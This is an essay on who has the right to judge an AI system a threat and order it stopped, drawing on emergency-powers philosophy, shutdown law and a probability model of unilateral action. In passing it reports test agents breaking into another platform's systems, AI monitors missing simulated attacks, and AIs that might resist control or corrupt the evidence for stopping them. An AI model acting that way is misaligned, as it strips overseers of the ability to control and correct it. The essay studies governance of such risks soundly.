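# Who should decide that an AI is a threat: small groups acting alone and institutions deciding together

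## The decision and the parties who could make it

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American company that builds AI models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no specific details of the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer.

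Someone in the government had judged a system too dangerous to leave as it was, and the judgement took effect within hours. People have long debated who should make such judgements about quarantines, grounded aircraft and preventive war. The AI systems at issue here are mostly frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Fears about them range from misuse, such as a criminal getting help with a cyberattack, to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop it.

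In unilateral action, a party that sees the danger and has the means to act decides on its own judgement, without the agreement of others who are affected or who share the power to act. A collective decision requires several parties to agree under a rule fixed beforehand. A few people can act quickly, but nobody checks them if they are wrong. Requiring a large group to agree makes a rushed decision less likely, but it also makes the decision easier to stall. US law has barely addressed this choice. The June order was an export control, and Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found that as of early October 2026 no American instrument written for AI gave anyone the power to halt a system already in operation.

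### From a warning to military force

The mildest option is to warn. A warning leaves the decision with whoever already held it, so Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) do not count it as control in *Who Can Say No?*. By their definition, people have control when they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that still changes the outcome. Warnings can still attract many supporters, as in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public call for an international capacity to pace the automated development of AI.

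A developer can go further with its own product. It can withhold a finished model. It can restrict access, as Anthropic did in June when it gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers and offered the public the same model with filters. Or it can pause training, which delays the next system but leaves the current ones running. A company can do any of this without permission, although a government may request it or try to compel it.

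In an ordered shutdown, an outside party compels the system to be stopped. The usual term is "kill switch", which covers both the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a system and the legal power to order it. The technical difficulty depends on scale. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND explains that a shutdown in a single building could be as easy as pulling a plug, while a worldwide one might require shutting down the internet. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor interviewed for the same article, adds that an AI agent consists of a model and a small program around it, called the harness, and that a harness cut off from one company's model can switch to another's.

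Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses to a catastrophic loss of control into three classes. The lowest class consists of closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. In the middle class, authorities cut networks and deny the AI computing power. In the highest class, they shut down electricity and industrial production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an even worse outcome.

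Seizure of hardware, sabotage and military force do not require the developer's cooperation. Seizure takes the chips or the data centre from the developer, sabotage damages them in secret, and an armed attack destroys them openly. Gruetzemacher notes that once a system has entrenched itself across several countries, the response will require either coordination among states or unilateral violations of their sovereignty.

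This scale ranks measures by how much compulsion they use, which only roughly indicates how much harm they do. A lawful order to shut down a power grid could kill hospital patients, while seizing one warehouse of chips might harm only the owner. The measures available also depend on timing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down systems confined to data centres as relatively straightforward technically. Withholding a release or restricting access no longer affects copies that have already spread, so anyone who waits for better evidence may have only the harsher measures left.

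### The possible deciders

The parties who could take these steps differ in knowledge and reach. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and observe that different parties now hold these, with no structure connecting them.

An employee may be the first to see trouble, and can report it, refuse to keep working, resign in public or, with the right credentials, shut the AI down. Shutting it down is risky for the employee unless the employer has promised protection. Toyota lets any assembly-line worker pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and promises not to punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same protection for people who object to the release of an AI system.

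A company's leadership or board directs the engineers, controls the logs and shutdown switches, and can act within minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then overhauled its response procedure. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an automated monitor now alerts staff, who must pause the suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. But a company can stop only its own systems, and may lose ground to competitors when it does.

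An executive agency can bind every company in its country, and may hold intelligence that no company sees. The US Commerce Department sent the June letter, as an official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A court normally hears both sides before it orders a halt or lifts one, but it has to wait until somebody brings a case. A legislature seldom rules on a single emergency and is better suited to deciding beforehand who may act. One bill before the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems down, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes roughly this dilemma over who should control a shutdown switch. State control would give the government a very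 serious power to intervene in private companies' systems, but developer control would leave the last safeguard with firms that are racing each other to build stronger models.

A coalition of states can reach further than any one of its members. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* argues for a disarmament treaty between the United States and China because it could make everybody feel more secure, though the columnist expects that attempts at regulation will probably fail. The members of an international body could in principle agree in advance to give it a standing power to decide whether an AI is a threat. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly established has so far worked by issuing warnings. In September 2026 it cautioned that containing the Hugging Face incident offers no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

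Whether any of these parties acts unilaterally depends on which group we consider. When a board of nine directors votes to halt a model, it decides collectively within the company but acts alone towards its customers. An agency may act lawfully for its country and still act alone with respect to the courts, if no judge reviews the order first, or with respect to other states whose citizens are affected. Foreign nationals cannot vote in US federal elections, but the June order covered those inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

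Philosophers make a related distinction between internal and external legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, the subjects of a state with a right to rule may owe it obedience, but foreigners and other states usually owe it no more than non-interference. Calling a decision "unilateral" is therefore always incomplete without specifying with respect to whom.

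### Legitimacy, authority and accountability

Legitimacy is the right to decide for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this normative sense with the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive one, in which a regime is legitimate when people believe in it. People have believed in and willingly obeyed rulers who had no right to rule, so it is clearer to use "legitimacy" for the right and "acceptance" for the belief.

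Practical authority is the recognised power to give orders that others have a duty to follow. Expertise does not provide it, because an expert's judgement gives people a reason to believe something but leaves them free to ignore the advice. Correctly concluding that a model is dangerous does not by itself give a researcher the authority to switch off somebody else's computers.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can reverse it or impose a penalty. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a file is not enough for accountability, because it does not oblige any particular body to examine the file.

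People disagree about who belongs in the forum. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish the view that the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power from the view that they answer to those affected by their decisions. A US agency that halts a model could be fully accountable on the first view, because it answers to Congress, but hardly accountable on the second, because it barely answers to, say, a hospital in Lisbon that relied on the model.

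An example from outside AI shows how authority, legitimacy and accountability differ. Suppose a harbour master orders a ship with a leaking chemical cargo to leave port and anchor off a village down the coast. Port law empowers her to give the order and obliges the captain to obey, so she has authority. The villagers had no say in the port's rules. Whether anyone had the right to expose them to the cargo is a question of legitimacy, which port law cannot settle. If no court or minister will hear the villagers' complaint, she is not accountable to them. A ship's mate who radios a warning to the village has no authority over anyone, but he is accountable to the captain, who can demand an explanation and dismiss him.

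### False alarms and missed threats

Whoever decides whether an AI is a threat can make two errors. A false alarm is acting against a system that was not a threat, and a missed threat is failing to act against one that was. Perez finds both errors in the use of about the simplest stop mechanism, the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly can also injure people, because the escalator stops at once.

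AI raises the stakes both of acting wrongly and of failing to act. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that triggering a stop too aggressively or without clear standards could itself cause disruption and economic harm. But current procedures can also miss threats. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies several flaws in current frameworks, including that they require confirmed harm even for risks that call for action before any harm occurs, and that they assess incidents one at a time and so miss cumulative harm. Automated monitoring can miss threats too. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitor on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, and that the monitor never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight every time.

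On the same evidence, a decider who wants to miss fewer threats must usually accept more false alarms. OpenAI's 30-minute rule accepts more false alarms, because the activity stops unless somebody shows the alarm to be false. Anthropic objected to the June order on the grounds that a narrow flaw in a model's safeguards is no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, which puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. The same standard need not apply to every decision. It seems reasonable to demand far more evidence for a missile strike, which may start a war if it is mistaken, than for pausing a test, which may waste a day's work.

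It is hard to establish how often each error happens. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and no stop occurred in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly clear legal authority to intervene for harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and agentic systems. The figures suggest that failures to stop are common, though harms such as deepfakes are far less serious than a catastrophe. They provide little evidence about false alarms, because a database of harms would probably not include harmless systems that were stopped without good reason.

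Urgency makes the choice harder. Perez considers courts and agencies weak against catastrophic harms that unfold too quickly for them to build a record. One remedy is to decide in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading at a level fixed beforehand, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people could write such a rule while everyone was calm. Gruetzemacher favours automatic stops of this sort for accidental loss of control, which ends once someone disconnects the systems involved from each other. Against an AI that deliberately tries to undermine human control and adapts to each countermeasure, he favours a planned series of increasingly severe measures, which people authorise deliberately and keep in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Authorising these measures takes time that people may not have.

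Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that when nobody can undo a decision, meaningful control exists only before the point of no return. This is a reason to stop a system early if it might copy itself beyond anyone's reach. It is also a reason to wait if the stop is itself irreversible, as bombing a data centre would be.

When the evidence is secret, outsiders cannot judge which situation they are in. The decisive facts may be held by the company under suspicion or by an intelligence service, and publishing them can do damage, for example by teaching others how to defeat a model's safeguards. AI adds a difficulty of its own, according to Perez, because a capable agent can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. The Irish Times' columnist rejects leaving the decision to the few people with access and training, arguing that in a democracy everyone has a right to take part in debates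 about how to manage dangerous technologies. The public can help set the rules and still leave a particular alarm to specialists, but someone has to choose the specialists and decide what they may do.

### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply whether the decider is one engineer or a group of states:

1. What mandate did the decider have? It might come from a statute, a contract, a vote or a treaty, and some deciders have none.
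2. What evidence did the decider have, and could anyone else examine it?
3. How much time was there, as distinct from how much the decider claimed there was?
4. Who could overrule the decision before or while it took effect?
5. Who answered for it afterwards, to whom, and at the risk of what penalty?

The power to overrule a decision is a separate safeguard from the duty to answer for it afterwards. Grant and Keohane illustrate the difference with the US Constitution, in which the president's veto is a check on a decision while it is being made and impeachment holds someone accountable after the fact. In an emergency there may be no time to consult whoever holds the veto, so more depends on accountability afterwards. The prospect of a penalty may still restrain a decider who expects to be around to face it, but a penalty can't reverse a strike on the wrong data centre.

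## Philosophical argument: what gives anyone the right to decide for others

Suppose the director of an AI laboratory learns at noon that a rival company will connect its newest model to the open internet at six that evening. A contact inside the rival has sent him test logs, which convince him that the model will copy itself beyond anyone's control once it is online. If he published the logs, he would expose the contact and show others how to set such a model loose. His engineers have found a way into the rival's data centre and could disable the system within an hour, but no statute, contract or treaty authorises him to do that. The rival's managers insist the model is safe. Their data centre also handles ambulance dispatch for two cities, so people could die if the director shuts it down over a false alarm.

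The director's confidence about the danger can seem to settle whether he may act, and philosophers of authority disagree about how far it does.

One simple view is that nobody has authority over people who have not agreed to it. On this view, the director has no authority over the rival's staff, because they never agreed to take his orders. But most citizens never agreed to their government's rule either, so the view leads to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a kind of philosophical anarchism, on which no existing state is legitimate and perhaps none could be. A minister who ordered the rival to stop would then have no more authority than the director.

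Other philosophers base authority on urgent ends, such as security or basic justice, that people can achieve only if some power coordinates them. The director might say that preventing a catastrophe is such an end. A. John Simmons, who defends the consent view, offers a counterexample in which one state annexes part of another and then governs it well. The annexation still seems wrong, so governing well does not seem to be enough for authority. Defenders of the urgent-ends view can reply that people are reacting to the injustice and violence that real annexations nearly always bring. If so, the director's case depends on his being unlike most people who break into a competitor's computers, and nobody else can check that at noon.

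### Raz: authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), justified authority by what it does for the people under it. His "normal justification thesis" holds that one person normally has authority over another if she will probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating his directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz's "dependence thesis" holds that the directives should be based on those same reasons. The directives also replace her own weighing of the matter, rather than being one more reason for her to weigh.

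A mountain guide tells a climber to turn back at two o'clock. She wants to live, so she already has a reason to turn back if the weather is closing in, and the guide reads the weather better than she does. If she reconsidered whenever the summit looked close, she would lose the benefit of having a guide. However, his authority covers only the climb.

This account could favour experts. Raz accepted that authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject, so an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's judgement on the safety of drugs. The director can argue in the same way. The rival's engineers presumably do not want to cause a catastrophe. If he reads the logs better than they do, they will follow their own reasons better by obeying him, so he has authority to tell them to keep the model offline.

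Even if this argument succeeds, it establishes only that the engineers would have a duty to follow his instruction. It would not obviously permit him to break into their data centre if they refuse, because a power to impose duties is different from a liberty to enforce them. The encyclopedia treats these as separate concepts of authority, and a theory that explains one may not explain the other.

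The secrecy of his evidence is a further problem. Raz held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains "know" as forming reliable beliefs, and criticises the condition. If the condition holds, the director's argument fails, because the engineers see only a competitor who claims to have alarming documents and won't show them. Without it, people could have a duty to obey someone whose claim they couldn't tell from a bluff.

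The required expertise may also not exist. Peter points out in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise is not available. A guide has watched hundreds of afternoons on the same mountain and learned from the ones he misjudged. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting which models will escape, so the director may know more about these logs than anyone else and still not predict reliably.

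Critics have long complained that the service conception justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) rejects one version of this complaint, that Raz put no substantive limits on authority, and finds that he did, though "reluctantly and equivocally". Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of the legitimacy of political authorities. One reason to think so is that the test would seem to give an adviser who would set taxes better than parliament a claim to set them, whatever the voters had decided.

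Many of Raz's critics also thought that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz's *The Problem of Authority* responds to this objection by considering whether consent or membership of a community could supply the bond. He modified parts of his account there but still defended it. He also limited it to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Under that limit, a person might be free to choose a husband without deferring to an expert matchmaker, but a company about to release a dangerous system has little ground to insist on deciding for itself.

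### Estlund: being right and being the boss

The philosopher David Estlund denies that expertise in itself gives someone authority. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference from knowing best to having the right to rule. A doctor may well know what a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In politics most people have not consented, so a ruler needs some other justification.

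Estlund looks for a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, including some mistaken ones. He argues that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, this would not entitle others to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. But he does not give everyone a veto. For example, he gives no moral weight to objections from people who believe that their race should rule others. The director does not meet this standard because he stands to gain if the rival's product fails, so a reasonable person could obviously doubt that he knows best.

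The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that Estlund's test comes very close to a circular defence of democracy, and that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Caplan is right that a lot depends on who decides which objections are reasonable. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that some reasonable citizens could doubt the economists' superiority, whether or not he does, and that this is enough to block the economists' claim to rule. His reply is stronger against a competitor that keeps its logs secret than against economists, whose work anyone can read.

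Estlund shows that fairness, like expertise, is not enough to give anyone the right to decide for others. A coin flip is fair in that everyone has the same chance of influencing the result, which is zero, and it costs much less than an election. Yet hardly anyone would accept a government chosen that way. People seem to want a procedure that takes account of their views because they expect it to do better than chance.

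His own position, epistemic proceduralism, combines the two concerns. A decision binds people when it comes from a procedure that is acceptable to all reasonable points of view and tends to reach correct answers more often than a random procedure would. His model is the jury trial, where evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation make the process fairly good at convicting only the guilty. If a jury wrongly acquits someone, other citizens still have a duty not to punish him privately, and if it wrongly convicts someone, the jailer still has a duty not to let him go. Within limits, these duties hold because the procedure is good enough.

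Estlund requires only modest accuracy, and he does not rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, the result that majority decisions by many slightly reliable voters are very reliable. He doubts that we can assume voters are even slightly reliable, because people who share a prejudice can do worse than chance.

The director looks much like a vigilante on this account, since he would be investigator, judge and executioner. But Estlund's argument against vigilantes depends on there being an adequate public system. Where there is none, he thinks at least some private punishments would be permissible. So it matters a great deal whether any court or agency could hear the case before six. If a judge could issue an order by four o'clock, the director should go to the judge and accept a refusal. If no public body could act in time, Estlund's argument no longer rules out intervening, but it does not give the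 director a right to intervene either. He would be acting on untested evidence to prevent a harm that has not happened, and the permission to punish known wrongdoers does not obviously cover that.

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), Estlund also offers a theory of how authority can arise in an emergency. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says to help the injured. Joe refuses. It would be odd if he could escape a duty to obey by behaving badly, so Estlund concludes that his refusal is void and that she has the authority she would have had if he had agreed. He calls this "normative consent". Her authority survives modest mistakes. If she sends Joe for bandages and he correctly thinks that water should come first, he should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high.

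The director might hope to have the same authority as the flight attendant, since he too faces an urgent situation and claims to know what it requires. But Joe can see the wreckage and the uniform, and he has no good reason to doubt that she is trying to help. The rival's managers have several reasons to doubt the director, so it is far from clear that they would be wrong to refuse. Estlund also applies the idea only to authority, not to the use of other people's property. He notes that if someone wrongly refuses to lend you a car, you still may not take it. So even if the managers had a duty to obey the director, that would not permit him to get into their machines.

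### Buchanan and Keohane: a standard for institutions

Estlund's jury presupposes a state with courts, but a dangerous model could affect many countries, and no world electorate exists to authorise anyone to deal with it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane try to say when an international body has the right to rule. They begin by rejecting some simpler tests. The consent of states can't be sufficient, because a tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies is better, but a weak country has little choice but to join the World Trade Organization, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. A vote of the whole world would require a global public that does not exist.

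One element of their own "Complex Standard" is still that an international institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, though not necessarily of every such state. If a democracy waging an unjust war objected to an institution's attempts to restrain it, the objection would not make the institution illegitimate.

Buchanan and Keohane call the next criterion minimal moral acceptability. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include subsistence, physical security and freedom from slavery. This is much weaker than requiring full justice. They think people disagree too deeply about justice for the criterion to require more at present, and that withholding support from every unjust institution would make progress towards justice harder.

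Comparative benefit requires an institution to provide something people could not otherwise get. The institution's legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better, could replace it without too much disruption and would itself meet the moral minimum. An AI emergency panel that took three weeks to convene would do badly by this standard if a faster one were available.

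An institution has integrity when what it does matches its own declared goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane's example of failure is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. For Buchanan and Keohane, the most damning charge is that the UN's oversight bodies did not follow their own accountability procedures.

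Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these conditions, so the standard also includes what Buchanan and Keohane call epistemic virtues. The institution must produce reliable information and provide it in usable form to those who hold it to account. It must give public reasons for its most consequential policies. It must also let people challenge the terms of accountability, including who the judges are and whose interests they represent. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable to its biggest donors, but this did little for the people affected by its rules. Independent outside groups must check and interpret what the institution publishes. If it refuses to release the information, outsiders may infer that something is wrong, as a buyer would if a seller refused to let a mechanic look at a used car.

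An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these criteria it meets. It can fall short on one or two and still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough and it has the means and the will to improve. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics.

A private company that breaks into another's data centre would meet almost none of these conditions. The director can't justify the break-in by saying that nobody else is able to act. Buchanan and Keohane call this reasoning "duty dumping", the assumption that someone has a duty merely because he has the resources and no one else is doing the job. He could instead take the logs to a body that met the conditions. The rival would then have a reason to obey that body's order even if it disagreed with it, but it has no such reason to obey the director.

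No such body exists for him to call, however, and the standard would be hard to apply to one created only hours earlier, because integrity, persistence in injustice and willingness to publish take months or years to show. We can use the standard to identify institutions that deserve a hearing, but a legitimate institution can still make a terrible decision in a particular case. Buchanan and Keohane also favour a very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency, because the public cannot respond to secret action by officials who do not answer to it. But a body that read the director's logs would have to keep them secret at least until the danger had passed, and outsiders would have to trust it for that long.

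### Locke's prerogative

John Locke addressed the problem of time in the *Second Treatise of Government*, published in 1689. He observed that legislatures do not sit continuously, are too large and slow for some tasks, and cannot foresee every accident. He argued that the executive therefore needs a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". In his example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but an official may have to pull it down to stop a fire from spreading from the house next door.

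The example resembles the director's plan, except that Locke gave the power to whoever holds the executive office, so a neighbour would not have it. The director could report the model to the head of government, who could order it offline without waiting for a statute if she honestly believed the public good required it.

Locke did allow private people to defend themselves when the law can't act in time. He thought you may kill a robber who attacks you on the road, because no court can give you your life back. But he had in mind someone who uses force or has shown a settled intention to use it. The rival's managers aren't threatening anyone, and the harm would come from their mistake. To use Locke's exception, the director would have to treat a carelessly built machine as a robber, on evidence only he has seen.

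The weak point of prerogative is who judges its use. Locke wrote that when an executive abuses the power and the legislature depends on him even to meet, there is no judge on earth and the people can only "appeal to Heaven", which in practice meant armed resistance. He also noticed that when people let a wise prince exceed the law because the results are good, his successors claim the same latitude for worse purposes. A director who stopped a real catastrophe might set a similar precedent for the next company that wanted to disable a competitor.

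The New Rambler's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law* describes prerogative as a judgement that courts and other ordinary institutions cannot second-guess. It discusses the historian Benjamin Straumann's argument that later writers have long misread Cicero's maxim, which gives the piece its title and which Locke cited with approval.

### The Roman dictatorship and Schmitt's exception

The Roman Republic tried to avoid letting the same person declare an emergency and hold the power to deal with it. According to *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004), the Senate decided that there was an emergency and one of the consuls then named a dictator, so the men who declared the emergency gained no emergency powers by doing so. The dictator could suspend ordinary legal protections but could not change the constitution. He held office for at most six months and could not extend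 his own term, which gave him good reason to finish the job. Modern governments mostly handle emergencies through ordinary legislation instead.

On Roman principles, the director should only raise the alarm. In the example he detects the danger, declares the emergency, carries out the response and profits from the result. Separating those roles would take little time if the bodies involved already existed. One panel could read the logs by two o'clock, and a different official, with no power to declare emergencies, could then take the model offline for a fixed number of days. But nobody could set up those bodies between noon and six. A time limit also offers little protection when the damage is permanent. Unlike a Roman dictator with a six-month term, someone who takes a model offline could make a city's ambulances miss calls within the first hour.

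The arrangement also depended on people continuing to respect it. Schmitt records in *Dictatorship* (1926) that the old office became impractical and that Rome appointed no dictators between 202 and 82 BC. Later in that period, the Senate instead called on the consuls to protect the state, and the consuls considered themselves free to act without legal restrictions against citizens labelled as enemies. In 82 BC a special law made Sulla dictator for an indefinite period, and Caesar later took the title for life. The extent of the old dictator's powers is disputed, and van den Berge challenges the common belief about them in *Roman Dictatorship*.

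Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who wrote that account, had drawn a much more radical lesson about emergencies in *Political Theology* (1922), which begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt argued that legal rules presuppose a normal situation, and that no constitution can list every extreme danger in advance or prescribe how officials must respond. At most it can specify who may act. Someone therefore has to decide whether the situation is exceptional and how to end it, and Schmitt concluded that whoever does so holds the real power in the state. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and the next year publicly defended Hitler's murder of his opponents as a judicial act.

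Schmitt is right that rules have limits. A law written in 2020 could not have described the director's logs, and any list of triggers will leave out some disaster. But the decider need not stand above the law. In Rome, the Senate declared the emergency and a separate official, the dictator, ended it, and a court can review a decision later even if no rule dictated it. Schmitt also moves too quickly from the fact that somebody will decide to a claim about who is entitled to decide. If the director disables the model and nobody stops or reverses him, he will have decided the exception for that evening. Schmitt's theory describes that success, and would describe the rival's equally well if its guards had kept him out, but it does not justify either one.

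### Gross and Dyzenhaus: breaking the law openly or staying within it

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross argued that governments do lasting damage when they stretch the law to fit an emergency, because the stretched rule remains after the danger has gone. He preferred to leave the rule as it was. An official who believes that only an illegal act can avert a catastrophe may break the law, provided she publicly acknowledges what she has done. The people then decide, directly or through their representatives, whether to approve. They can re-elect, pardon or indemnify her, or acquit her as jurors, but they can also convict her, sue her or vote her out.

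The official can't know in advance which it will be. Gross sees this uncertainty as a safeguard, because someone who may go to prison will think harder about whether the act is necessary. Approval does not make the act legal, and the next official who does the same thing takes the same risk.

Of the theories considered here, Gross's comes closest to letting the director act, though Gross wrote about public officials, and a private executive does not answer to voters. By analogy, the director would have to disable the system, announce that evening that he had done it, hand the logs to a prosecutor and await trial. He would also have to believe that nothing lawful would work, which is hard to claim if he has not contacted anyone.

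The public would then have to judge whether the model would have escaped, which nobody can observe if it stays offline. The director can always claim that he prevented a disaster, and the rival can always deny it. A false alarm may therefore look like a success unless independent experts can examine the model afterwards. Ratification also depends on the public including the people harmed. If the two cities are in another country, a jury in the director's country would be forgiving him on behalf of people it does not represent.

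David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher, replied to Gross in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) and related essays. He thinks Gross concedes too much to Schmitt by allowing that officials must act outside the law in an emergency. He also doubts that a frightened public will deliberate carefully afterwards, since it may simply thank whoever claims to have saved it. And if the legislature passes an act of indemnity, the illegal conduct becomes part of the law, which Gross wanted to prevent.

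Dyzenhaus holds that legality includes principles such as fairness and reasonableness as well as enacted rules, and that judges, legislators and officials share the work of keeping emergency decisions within it. They may have to invent new institutions, such as a tribunal that hears secret intelligence while a security-cleared lawyer argues for the person who is not allowed to see it. Dyzenhaus distinguishes such real controls from legal "grey holes", in which officials observe some legal form but nobody can effectively challenge the decision. He considers grey holes worse than the open absence of law because they make unchecked power look lawful.

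He would send the director to a judge. A duty judge with a technical adviser could read the logs in private, hear a cleared advocate for the rival by telephone, and order the company to delay the connection for 48 hours. The ambulance service would keep running during the delay, and the order would expire unless the director proved his case at a full hearing. The director could not disable anything himself.

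However, the judge, the adviser and the advocate must already be available. Dyzenhaus can criticise a state that has failed to provide them, but that does not help anyone at noon. A hastily arranged hearing might also turn into a grey hole. If the judge sees only the logs the director chose, does not understand them and signs at half past five, the decision is still the director's, now with a court's seal on it. Gross could fairly say that an openly illegal act would at least have shown the public who was responsible.

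### Scarry: deliberating before the emergency

Gross and Dyzenhaus both treat time as scarce once an emergency has begun. Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar who has written about war and nuclear weapons, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people can do much of their thinking before it begins. She rejects the claim, often made by leaders, that there is no time to deliberate and that everyone must therefore defer to them. In her view, people don't have to choose between thinking and acting quickly, and she gives examples of ordinary people doing both.

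One of Scarry's examples is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A bystander who finds someone without a pulse can act within seconds because other people have already spent years deliberating. Doctors have studied what works, teachers have turned it into a few steps, and the bystander has practised them on a dummy. Scarry also describes mutual-aid agreements in Canadian communities and the Swiss nuclear shelter programme, which provides places for the whole population, not only its leaders. Her constitutional example is the requirement that the US Congress declare war, which forces its members to give reasons in public before the country uses force.

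Six hours can be enough for a joint decision if the companies have rehearsed it. The two companies could have agreed a year earlier that any laboratory receiving a documented alarm would postpone a connection for three days. They could have named independent evaluators with access to both firms' systems and practised the procedure every few months, including switching the ambulance service to a backup. The director would then call at noon, the evaluators would read the logs by two, and the model would stay offline while they examined it. He would not need the right to decide for his rival, because the rival would have accepted the rule before either company knew which of them it would bind.

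Scarry's examples work partly because the emergencies are familiar. Hearts stop in much the same way each time, so a drill can fit the next case. A model might fail in a way nobody has practised for, and people trained to follow a procedure may then follow the wrong one quickly and confidently. The declaration of war is also a weaker example than resuscitation, since Congress has not declared war since 1942, although the United States has fought several wars in that time. A drill also requires the parties to agree beforehand, and the company most likely to release a dangerous model may have declined to take part.

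## Formal models: how the number who must agree changes the errors

Whether one person or a group should decide depends partly on how often each would be wrong. Simple probability models can show how the errors change with the agreement threshold, the number of members who must agree before the group acts. In a group of five, any member can act alone if the threshold is one, and any member can prevent action if it is five.

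### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported one or two dozen European rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. Because nobody else's doubts could stop Austin, it was enough that he had the highest opinion of the idea, even if his judgment was generally no worse than his neighbours'.

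Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several well-meaning parties can take an action alone, the group will take it too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, n parties consider an act that has a true value V for everyone. Nobody knows V, but each party estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, so one party's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

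Suppose that V is −1, which means the act is harmful. A party acts wrongly only if its error is greater than +1. If p is the probability of such an error, each party holds back with probability 1 − p, and all n hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them takes the harmful act is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 0.159, so a single party takes the harmful act 15.9 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one party takes it rises to about 50 per cent with four parties, 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with twenty, although no individual's judgement is any worse.

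Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value, and the overestimate is likely to be larger when there are more bidders.

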